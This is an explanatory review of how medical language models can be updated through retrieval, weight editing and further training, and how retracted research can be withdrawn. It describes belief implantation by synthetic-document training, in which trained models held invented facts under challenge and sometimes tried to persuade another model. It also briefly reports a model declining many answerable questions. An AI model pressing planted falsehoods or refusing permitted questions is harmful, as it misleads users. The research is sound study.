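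The usual test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have written next. With normal instructions, ROME's success on Llama 3 8B was 78.3% when the researchers cut the answers off and 55.6% when the model stopped by itself. Some edited models repeated the answer many times. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one gave the expected "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". So part of the drop comes from models that give the new answer and then spoil it by continuing, which would still be a serious failure in a reply about a drug dose.

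GRACE also had trouble detecting when a stored edit applied. Adding instructions before the question cut its success from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues didn't test in-context editing, and they acknowledge that it might answer questions better than the editors they did test. Making 1,000 edits in a row cut average success to about 10%.

### What newer methods have recovered

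Fine-tuning, a method researchers had dismissed, recovered much of the lost performance. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues, including some of the same team, argue that earlier studies had set fine-tuning up badly. Those studies trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. The team instead went through the whole list in small batches several times, as in ordinary training. This change alone raised FT-M's success on 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%.

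The full method, LocFT-BF, trains only a small part of the network, usually one matrix in one layer. After 3,000 edits, three models gave the new answer in free writing at least 98.8% of the time on all three datasets. Under the same conditions, AlphaEdit succeeded on zsRE 64.5% of the time with Llama 3 8B and 3.3% with Mistral 7B. LocFT-BF also remained effective at 100,000 edits on a model with 72 billion parameters. In the smaller models, training almost any single layer could install the new facts, which weakens the idea that each fact is stored in one place that can be found and edited.

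Edited models still often fail when a prompt is reworded. Success on reworded prompts ranged from 12% to 76%, although the lowest figures come from CounterFact, where the reworded prompt begins with irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues say training on several wordings of each fact helps.

The main LocFT-BF results also leave out locality. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) measured it and found that after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, LocFT-BF kept only 1.9% of the answers that should have stayed the same. General ability fell from 62.1% to 41.9%, whereas the original study had reported almost no loss. Ordinary training keeps raising the new answer's probability towards 100% and doesn't limit how the probabilities of the alternatives change. KLOD stops raising it at 85% and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other words.

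On CounterFact, KLOD raised locality to 44.8% with edit success still at 99.7%, but paraphrase success fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. More than half of the neighbouring answers still changed when they shouldn't have. On zsRE, locality rose from 51.2% to 86.5%, with a much smaller loss on paraphrases. These scores rely on teacher forcing, although Jeong and colleagues report similar behaviour when the model writes freely.

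GLIME, a method from Jung and colleagues, rehearses earlier edits and also trains on examples of good and bad answers to unrelated prompts. After GLIME edits from the MQuAKE dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer in free writing 83.0% of the time, and 80.0% when the question was reworded. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 60.4% and 51.4%. GLIME's score for locality, which measures how well edits leave unrelated answers unchanged, was still only 37.9%.

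By late 2026, the best editing methods can reliably make a model give a new answer to the question used in the edit. They are less reliable when the question is reworded, and they often change the model's answers about related facts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) adds that tests of a model's output can't show whether the new knowledge has replaced the old or only hides it.

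### Why medical evidence rarely fits

ROME and the methods built on it represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as ("the Space Needle", "is located in", "Seattle"). Some medical facts have this form, such as whether a regulator has approved a particular drug for a particular disease, but most recommendations don't. The 2025 Spanish advice on rectal cancer might become ("rectal cancer", "management option", "watch and wait"), which drops all the qualifiers that keep the recommendation safe.

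ROME makes this worse by taking its key from the last token of the subject's name, where the model can use only the text up to that point. In "rectal cancer that has responded completely to treatment", the condition comes too late to affect the key for "rectal cancer". The edited layer therefore produces the same new value for a patient whose tumour has vanished and one whose tumour has only shrunk. Later layers would have to separate the two cases, and ROME doesn't train them to do so. Putting the condition first may not help much, because ROME averages the key over random prefixes so that the edit works whatever comes before the name.

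Doses and durations come closest to fitting this kind of edit, but a dose usually depends on age, weight or kidney function, and each combination would need its own edit. A change from "should" to "may" alters how strongly a guideline recommends something without changing the subject or the treatment. New recommendations, the most common kind of change that Zeng and colleagues found, may have no old answer to replace. An edit to a drug's approved uses may also leave the answer to "which drugs treat this disease?" unchanged. Meng and colleagues note that ROME stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle."

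Some newer editors accept longer text. The one in *AnyEdit++* (2026) was tested on passages of mathematics, computer code, news and poetry, among other subjects. Splitting prose into three-part facts for an older editor can make a model's answers worse than leaving it unedited. In *EvoEdit* (2025), a Llama 3 model edited with AlphaEdit scored 16.1 for word overlap with the reference answers, while the unedited model scored 37.5. Word overlap doesn't reliably show whether a dose or a patient group is right, so anyone who edits medical text into a model should check the answers one qualifier at a time, as with retrieval.

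### What should the rest of the model say afterwards?

Even an editing method that always changed the targeted fact correctly would leave open which of the model's other beliefs should change with it. Philosophers call this problem belief revision, and they have no single accepted theory of how a rational agent should adjust its other beliefs on learning something new. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that model editing has inherited the problem without a clear standard for success, and they list 12 difficulties.

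Several of these problems apply directly to medical evidence. An edit request normally consists of a prompt and an answer, with no source or indication of how strong the evidence is, so an editor can't weigh a new trial against the old ones as a review team would. New information can also leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American or both Canadian. Similarly, learning that a guideline no longer recommends a drug doesn't settle what should replace it. Many claims are too vague to have one correct answer, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which one dataset labels as true.

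Another difficulty is that a model may not have beliefs to revise. It learned from text by many authors and may reproduce different views in different contexts, so it isn't clear whose view an edit changes. A model's confidence can also show both in its wording and in the probabilities it assigns to words, and an edit may change one without the other.

To show what a clear standard might look like, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about people and things, with built-in connections, so that where someone studied made certain occupations more likely. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by fixed rules, to the same sentences. For a simple fact, it estimates the probability of an answer from how often that answer has appeared:

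probability = (1 + times this answer appeared) ÷ (number of possible answers + times any answer appeared)

Each edit comes with a stated weight of evidence. If there are two possible answers, and the old one has appeared nine times and the new one never, the new answer's probability after adding one to each count is 1 ÷ 11, or 9%. The new answer would need to appear 189 times to reach 95%. An edit that simply makes the model sure of the new answer changes the model as if all that evidence had arrived, whether or not it has.

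The researchers then edited single facts by fine-tuning and compared the results with the Bayesian answers. The model got the edited statement right every time. But when the edit should also have changed a connected answer, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. For example, after an edit to where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied, the model should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The researchers tested only one editing method on a tiny model, and they acknowledge that larger models may do better.

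In a 2023 paper, Pinter and Elhadad go further, arguing that nobody should treat language models as editable stores of facts. They recommend alternatives such as updating the documents a model retrieves. Hase and colleagues reply that developers will still need to control what a model has learned, so the problem is worth solving. They also cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning. If so, models may already have some ability to revise beliefs sensibly, which a better editing method could use.

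Another reply is that updating medical advice doesn't require a general theory of belief. A guideline panel has already weighed the evidence and written down what should change, how strongly and for whom. Maintainers can take its text as the standard and treat the model as a database, which is one of the views Hase and colleagues consider. The maintainers would then be responsible for keeping the model's answers consistent, so after each edit they would have to find and change the other answers that depend on it. The panel's text won't list every such answer, and each extra edit could disturb a neighbouring fact.

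## Further training, and how the three methods compare

Further training suits a large body of new evidence that nobody has broken down into the separate claims that editing needs.

### Ways to train a released model

Continual pretraining continues the model's original training. Developers feed it more documents, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs is narrower. Someone writes a question about antibiotics for a child's urinary infection, along with the right answer, and trains the model to produce that answer. In synthetic-document training, another language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the new fact as established, and developers train the model on these as if they were ordinary documents.

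Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes any of these cheaper. It freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows, so training sets only about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. ROME's edit is also a low-rank correction, with a rank of 1, but it is calculated with a formula rather than learned through training. Developers can keep a LoRA correction in a separate file, called an adapter, and remove it to restore the original model.

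### Why one reading is rarely enough

Each training step makes the words of a passage a little more likely in that context. After one pass over the Academy's new guidance, "seven days or fewer" would become slightly more likely in sentences like the Academy's. A pharmacist's question about how many tablets to dispense shares few words with those sentences, and most of the older training text still favours the longer course.

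Repetition alone helps a model learn the wording of a fact more than it helps the model use the fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on invented facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. In one experiment, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents. They did much worse when they had to use the fact indirectly, such as when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

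Models typically learned a new fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. A guideline change that appears in one PDF and a dozen news reports falls far short of that.

### Forgetting, and mixing old text back in

Training a model on new text can make it lose old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The main remedy is replay, which mixes older text into each round of training. When a review team adds a trial, the earlier trials stay in the analysis without extra work, but a model may need to be trained on the old material again.

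In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested replay over a long series of updates. They divided Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 monthly collections from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first month, then updated it on each later month in order. For comparison, they also trained seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years.

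The main score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The table compares models trained under three replay policies with one trained from scratch on all the months' data together.

| Text used in each monthly round | Perplexity on older months | Perplexity on the newest month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 8.5% higher | 1.1% lower |
| Half new, half spread over all earlier months | 0.7% higher | 0.7% higher |
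| An equal share for every month so far | 0.1% higher | 4.5% higher |

Giving every month an equal share of the training text protects old knowledge best, but by the final round the newest month supplies less than 1% of the text. Splitting the text evenly between new and old was a better compromise. When Li and colleagues also made the training steps smaller from one month to the next, the updated model practically matched the series of retrained models on older text. It did better on new text, partly because a model retrained every two years is often out of date. The seven retrainings took 2.6 times as much computing as the whole sequence of updates.

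The comparison somewhat favors updating, because the updated model was trained on 440 billion tokens in all and the last retrained model on only 220 billion. When the updated model was also trained on 220 billion, its perplexity on older text was about 2.5% higher than the last retrained model's. Li and colleagues also had trouble finding accuracy tests that gave a clear signal at this scale, so their results are better evidence about predicting text than about answering questions.

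Replay improved predictions of the manuals for NumPy, a long-established programming library, but worsened them for PyTorch, a newer one that changes quickly. Medicine also contains both stable and fast-changing knowledge. Anatomy textbooks from 2015 are still good training text, but guidelines from 2015 may teach the model advice that maintainers are trying to replace. Maintainers would do well to remove superseded guidelines from the text they replay, using the same status labels as in a retrieval index.

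Newly collected web text contains a lot of old material. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six released models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on pages that Common Crawl collected after each model's cutoff. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses were new to the archive, and the rest served as unplanned replay of older material. Five of the six models improved on questions about news from after their cutoff, and five improved on earlier news too. Average scores on 13 tests of general ability barely changed.

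Those averages combine many gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 switched from wrong to right on 25.3% of questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%, for a net gain of 12.2 points. Some of these switches must be due to guessing, since each question has only two possible answers. Even so, maintainers should compare results on their question bank item by item after each round, because the total can rise even when the model loses an important answer.

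Öncel and colleagues also found that a carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens did as well as a broader one of 40 billion, and that LoRA matched full training if its rank was high enough. Most of the improvement came in the first third of a run, which favours short, repeated runs. But the best step size for learning news differed by a factor of about ten from the best one for preserving general ability, so no single setting served both purposes.

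Commercial models show signs of similar updates. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in their scores. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and almost zero after that. This may be because its developer trained it further on a limited amount of newer text. The model also declined to answer nearly half the questions about the middle period, so part of the drop may come from questions it could have answered.

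### New facts and replaced facts

A hospital that cannot access a model's weights may still be able to pay the provider to fine-tune it, but in 2024 the results were poor. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested five models through OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services, using question-answer pairs about recent news, fictional people, changed medical guidance and renamed programming functions. It repeated the pairs up to 30 times during training. The OpenAI models memorised nearly all of the news questions, while the Google models learned almost nothing.

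A model that had memorised an answer often could not use it. One guideline had raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 for adults with no other illnesses. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o correctly gave the threshold as 75. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60.

Across all five models, accuracy on reworded or applied questions averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for changed ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that changed facts are harder because the model must replace an old answer wherever it occurs, but their detailed results only weakly support this. The average for changed facts combines 32% on medical cases with 6% on programming, and the medical score is slightly higher than the 29% for new facts about fictional people. The types of question also differed, and applying a guideline to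 a patient is harder than recognising a reworded question.

Later work on open models suggests that the strength of the old belief matters more than whether one exists. Slocum and colleagues tested claims ranging from recent events the model had never read about to an inverse cube law of gravity. After training on synthetic documents, most of the plausible replacements took hold, but those that contradicted basic science remained fragile. The probability a model assigned to the false answer before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most of their measures. A new dose or age limit is usually plausible, so it should be easier to teach than a claim that contradicts basic science.

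### Training on unfamiliar facts can increase false answers

Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model less reliable about other things. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of question-answer pairs that contained facts the model did not already know. The model learned those pairs much more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to give false answers rose linearly as it learned them.

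*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two explanations for these hallucinations from earlier work. A model trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge may treat later unfamiliar questions the same way, producing something that looks like an answer. Training also makes the newly learned names and numbers more probable in general, so they can appear where they don't belong.

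*FineTuneBench* describes a model that learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game in September 2024 was 103°F. When Wu and colleagues changed the year in the question to one still in the future, the model again answered 103°F, although the only correct response was that nobody could know. A medical model might learn "seven days or fewer" and then apply it to an infection that needs longer treatment. Stopping the training early would limit this problem but would also leave many of the new facts unlearned. Maintainers should therefore include questions with no known answer in the tests they run after every round of training.

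### How deeply a model holds a new fact

*Believe It or Not* contains the most detailed comparison of prompting, editing and training. Slocum and colleagues put 24 invented facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B using a persuasive system prompt, the editor AlphaEdit, or LoRA training on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used each fact in related tasks and kept to it under pressure.

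Prompting and training both affected how the model did related tasks, such as writing the software for a smart oven, but editing mostly did not. Only training held up well when the false fact was challenged. When the researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should reason from first principles, the prompted model often returned to the true answer, while the trained model seldom did. The trained model also kept to the false fact through a four-turn argument with another model, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

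Longer reasoning did not undo the effect of the training either. One trained model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

The researchers also used simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers mostly labelled the trained-in facts as true. A stricter classifier, tested on a smaller model, still identified most of them as false, but not the most plausible ones.

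This comparison puts editing at a disadvantage because each invented fact came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to cut into single sentences for AlphaEdit. It may also put prompting at a disadvantage, because a model should abandon a false claim under questioning. A real guideline is consistent with the rest of the model's knowledge and can be easier to defend.

The comparison also gives no reason to expect a trained model to weigh sources as a reviewer would. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and this made little difference to what the model learned. This result is in some tension with the evidence Hase and colleagues cite that models learn more from reliable sources. At least in this setting, consistency and clear repetition mattered far more than apparent authority.

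The most common side effect of synthetic-document training is that the model brings up the new fact when nobody asked about it. For example, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug to someone who wanted advice about a career in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduces this, and so does starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model isn't trained to produce.

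These precautions can worsen the opposite problem, where a model can recall a fact when asked but ignores it during a task. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe this problem in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. They got better results by leaving out the web pages and the marker, and by writing documents that resembled the task. For a medical model, that might mean adding case notes and discharge letters to the synthetic textbook passages. They also report that, after training, gpt-oss-120b ended 2% to 10% of its responses in gibberish and some models scored lower on standard tests.

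Standard tests can miss other damage. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The copies scored about the same as before on three tests of general ability but became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. Training on falsehoods may itself contribute to this, so the effect could be smaller with true medical updates.

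### Retrieval and training on the same questions

Further training can come close to the accuracy of retrieval when the collection is small and developers turn it into varied text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method called EntiGraph, which lists the people, things and ideas in a set of documents and has a language model write about the connections between them. Continual pretraining on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about the documents from 39.49% to 56.22%, without access to the documents during the test. That gain was more than 80% of the gain from retrieval, even though the search almost always found the right passage. Combining the training with retrieval worked better than retrieval alone.

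Facts that change several times are harder for every method. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) built a test from dated events between January 2024 and October 2025, including some that made earlier facts outdated within weeks. Jeff Bezos was the world's richest person for four weeks in 2024, so a question about everyone who held that position during the year requires earlier names as well as the latest one. Plain retrieval and several training methods both struggled, and their main failures included forgetting and confusing dates. Editing is poorly suited to such questions because it is designed to overwrite the old answer. Liu and colleagues propose a retrieval system that arranges the facts it finds on a timeline, which serves much the same purpose as validity dates in an index.

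If maintainers combine further training with editing, it is safer to train first. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an edited model, even on unrelated material, weakened the edits. Edit success fell by an average of 38.10% after full fine-tuning and 28.71% after LoRA. It is also safer to keep a list of edits to test and reapply after each round of training.

### Choosing a method

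The studies that compare methods directly used invented facts, small document collections and public events, so applying their results to clinical guidelines takes some judgement. The table combines these results with the evidence on retrieval and editing.

| | Retrieval | Editing | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Short: add the new document and label the old one | Short to make, longer to test | Longest: prepare text, train and retest the whole model |
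| Cost | Low per update, plus a search and extra text for each question | Little computing per fact, but much checking of neighbouring answers | High; synthetic documents alone cost about $16 to $80 per fact in 2025 |
| Reach into related questions | Good if the system searches and finds the right passage | Often poor | Good with varied documents, poor with a few question-answer pairs |
| Reversibility | Easy: restore or remove a document | Difficult once other edits follow | Remove a separate adapter, or return to a saved copy and lose later changes |
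| Traceability to a source | The answer can cite the passage | A log can record the edit, but the answer has no source | A log can record the training text, but not which document shaped an answer |
| Access needed | Any model that accepts documents | The weights | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |

Retrieval is the sensible starting point for most medical updates, because maintainers can correct it quickly and users can check the source. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), likewise recommends putting new knowledge in external documents first and keeping any edits small. Whether changing the weights is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails to search.

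An adapter makes training easier to undo, but only if developers keep it separate from the model's original weights. If one adapter is trained on 200 guideline changes, developers can't remove a single bad change without training the adapter again. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) describes a hybrid method that retrieves stored training updates when they are relevant to a question, so changes do not build up in the weights.

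Suppose a regulator halves the maximum dose of a common drug for patients with poor kidney function. Maintainers should add the new label to the index, hide the old one and make the system search whenever a question concerns that drug. Training on a few question-answer pairs could repeat the RSV failure, with the model quoting the new limit but ignoring it when asked about an actual patient. If the product has to work offline, an edit or a well-tested adapter may be worthwhile, provided maintainers also check that the model's answers for patients with normal kidney function still give the same dose as before.

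Further training is most useful when a new field of research opens, as happened with COVID-19. A model trained before the disease appeared lacks the basic vocabulary as well as the latest advice, and the disease soon comes up in questions about pregnancy, surgery and travel, many of which would not obviously call for a search. The training data should combine varied documents about the disease with older medical text. Treatment recommendations should stay in the retrieval index, because in a new field they change too often for any training schedule to keep up. A hospital without the staff to train and test a model would do better to rely on retrieval until its provider releases a newer model.

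If a preprint reports that a familiar drug prevents strokes, maintainers can index it, label it provisional, and remove it the same day if the finding is refuted. Training the model on the finding would be the wrong choice even if it were free. Synthetic documents work best when they all state the claim plainly, and Sutradhar and Roger's procedure deliberately deletes hedging from them. A model trained that way could defend the preprint to a user who had read the larger trial that overturned it.

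## Withdrawing retracted findings

A retraction removes one reason for believing an answer, but the answer may still be right for other reasons. Unlike most new guidelines, a retraction doesn't give maintainers a replacement answer.

### What each kind of notice should change

*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), defines the terms. A retraction is a notice that an article is so flawed that readers cannot rely on its findings. An expression of concern draws attention to possible problems, often while the journal is still investigating. A correction fixes an error in a paper that otherwise stands. Supersession is different because the older work may have been sound.

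| Status | Effect on a model's answer |
|---|---|
| Retraction | Stop using the paper as support, and reassess every claim that relied on it |
| Expression of concern | Avoid relying on the paper alone, warn users who ask about it, and set a date to check again |
| Correction | Use the corrected text, and change the answer only if the error affected it |
| Supersession | Give the newer answer, and keep the older one for questions about the past |

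In the bank of dated questions, maintainers should treat retracted findings differently from superseded advice. They can give superseded advice an end date, because it was the right answer until then. A fabricated result was never right, so they should mark it "withdrawn". A retraction may change the answer to a question about what the evidence showed in 2015, but not to one about what guidelines recommended that year.

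An article's status can change after a notice is issued. An expression of concern can lead to a retraction or a correction, or stay in place permanently because the journal cannot settle the question. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) collected 219 much-discussed articles that databases had listed as retracted or doubtful. Publishers had retracted and then replaced or republished 26 of them, and had reinstated another. A simple "retracted" flag would also hide those newer versions.

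It is less clear whether the reason for a retraction should matter. Thelwall and colleagues point out that plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations do not make a finding false, whereas fraud and serious mistakes leave it without support. Cochrane tells its review authors to ignore the reason, because published notices may omit some reasons, for example after legal arguments. Both positions are reasonable, and maintainers can follow both by no longer citing any retracted paper and then checking whether its claim has other support. If a journal retracted a paper because it duplicated an earlier one, the earlier paper still supports the finding.

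### Where the notices come from, and how late they arrive

The news site Retraction Watch keeps a database of retractions. Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) of scholarly papers, acquired the database in September 2023 and made it free to use. Publishers can report retractions to Crossref themselves, but many had not. Crossref had about 14,000 retractions at the time and Retraction Watch had about 43,000, with some overlap, according to Information Today Europe's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*.

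Retraction Watch updates the data every working day. Users can download it as a spreadsheet or query it through an API, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*. Each record gives the paper's title, the date and type of notice, the reasons, and usually the identifiers of both the paper and the notice. Some records have no DOI. The database also includes corrections and expressions of concern, but covers them less completely. Crossref adds that the API can list the same retraction twice, once from the publisher and once from Retraction Watch.

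Pingoru's *Crossref incident* (2026) records delays to several kinds of data in Crossref's API on 29 May 2026, including Retraction Watch's retractions. A program that checks for new retractions during such a delay would find none, so maintainers should log both when the data last changed and when they last checked it.

Under NISO's voluntary practice, the publisher should add "RETRACTED:" to the start of the paper's title, including in the data it sends to other databases. The colon helps distinguish retracted papers from papers on subjects such as retracted teeth. The publisher should also watermark the PDF, link the paper and the notice to each other, and make the notice free to read. The practice does not cover corrections. It generally leaves titles unchanged for papers with an expression of concern, so a system that checks only titles will miss those warnings. Publishers also cannot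 watermark copies that people have already downloaded.

The longest delay comes before a retraction notice is issued. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found a median of 21.3 months between a trial's publication and its retraction, and a quarter of trials took more than seven years. Cochrane's *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021) mentions a study in obstetrics and gynaecology that was retracted after 18 years. Checking the database daily shortens only the last stage of this process.

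### How far a retracted trial spreads

In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. More than a third of these reviews were published after a trial they included had been retracted, so a check before publication could have caught the retraction.

The researchers could then reproduce 3,902 of the reviews' meta-analyses from the published data, and they recalculated each one without the retracted trials. After allowing for trials and reviews that appeared more than once, they estimated that the direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and its size changed by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most vulnerable.

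One review compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for preventing nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, nausea was 36% more common with droperidol, but the three trials left after removing the retracted ones showed no clear difference. The review also found no clear sign that droperidol caused more dizziness than a placebo, but all eight trials behind that result had been retracted, which left no evidence either way. A 2014 anaesthesia guideline that cited the review described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as "well established".

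Other research suggests that retractions affect pooled results less. Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies* cites a study in which the pooled estimate stayed within its original confidence interval 96% of the time after a retracted study was removed. This is compatible with VITALITY's results because the two studies used different measures. In the earlier example of three pooled heart drug trials, removing trial A moves the odds ratio from 0.73 to 0.79, well inside the original interval of 0.56 to 0.96. But the new interval runs from 0.54 to 1.15, so the result is no longer statistically significant. That is a small change by the measure in the study Cochrane cites, but a change in significance by VITALITY's.

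Retracted findings can also reach guidelines through reviews. Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews in which removing the retracted trials reversed at least one result that was statistically significant before the removal, after it, or both. They found 157 guideline documents that had used evidence from those reviews. A guideline may cite a review without using the affected result, so the recommendations in these documents are not necessarily wrong.

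A simple filter is less effective once a retracted finding has spread to other documents. Suppose three reviews include a retracted trial, and three different guidelines draw on each review. The finding is now in 13 documents (one trial report, three reviews and nine guidelines). A filter that blocks the trial's DOI removes only the trial report. The other 12 documents have not been retracted, and they include the guidelines that a medical search system ought to rank highest.

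These round numbers are an illustration, not an average. The reviews included only 312 of the 1,330 trials, so most trials spread no further by this route. There were about 2.7 reviews per included trial, although some reviews contained several. The 68 badly affected reviews led to about 2.3 guideline documents each, and the researchers did not trace guidelines for the other reviews. Xu and colleagues also report up to 13 per trial, but they count meta-analyses.

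### What models do with retracted papers

Models often treat retracted papers as sound. Thelwall and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 of the articles they had collected and asked it 30 times to rate the quality of each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. However, the prompt didn't ask about retractions, and some notices may have appeared after the model's cutoff. For a more direct test, the researchers took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It agreed about two-thirds of the time.

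*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known articles, all retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. GPT-OSS 120B missed 82% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B missed 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B missed 88%. When a model identified a retraction, any detailed explanation it gave was usually wrong.

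The models had some information about the subject. All three identified the same 14 retractions, while chance would have produced fewer than one such match. The prompt may also have lowered their scores, since the instruction was to answer "from its title and abstract". In many of the wrong answers, the only explanation was that the text gave no sign of a retraction.

When Thelwall gave the models 34,070 articles from eight journals, they wrongly called an article retracted in only about 0.1% of the answers he could classify. But when he asked whether the articles contained "clear errors", all three models answered yes for most of them. A model therefore can't make up for a missing retraction notice by judging the paper itself.

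Models miss retractions partly because their training text can repeat a finding many times without ever mentioning its withdrawal. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, reports that only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction.

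Chatbots can also wrongly flag sound papers as retracted when the author is notorious. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. They seem to have associated retractions with the name rather than with specific papers. When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some replies had become vaguer, such as "worth double-checking".

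Products with access to literature databases have done no better in some tests. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. The questions ranged from a general overview of the topic to whether and why the article had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, did not answer all five correctly for any article. The scoring was strict, and a reply that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong, but SciSpace also included the retracted article without a warning in its overviews of eight of the 15 topics.

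To see where retraction warnings get lost, the librarian Aaron Tay compared a famous retraction with one that had attracted almost no comment in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Ai2 Scholar QA mentioned the famous retraction, perhaps because other papers discussed it, but summarised the obscure paper without mentioning its retraction. Undermind caught only the obscure retraction, because its database included the word "RETRACTED" in that paper's title but not in the famous one's. Scite's assistant and Primo could each leave the warning out of an answer even when the paper's record was correctly marked.

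Tools that searched the open web found both retractions, helped by a Retraction Watch article about the obscure one. Every product Tay tried handled uploaded files poorly. ChatGPT and Gemini summarised a PDF of the retracted paper without warning, even when "RETRACTED" was stamped across its pages.

All of these product tests used versions from 2025 or earlier. Newer models with web search may do better, especially where someone has written about the retraction. Some evidence suggests that better data helps. MIT Technology Review reported that Consensus cited 18 retracted papers without a warning in one test, and only five of the same set after the company added several sources of retraction data.

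One test also suggests that larger models will use a clear status label if they are shown one. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each version had a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. However, the labels nearly stated the answer, and the test used legal corrections, not retracted medical papers. An AI model also did most of the checking, and Gracia co-founded a company that works on the problem.

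### A procedure for retrieval systems

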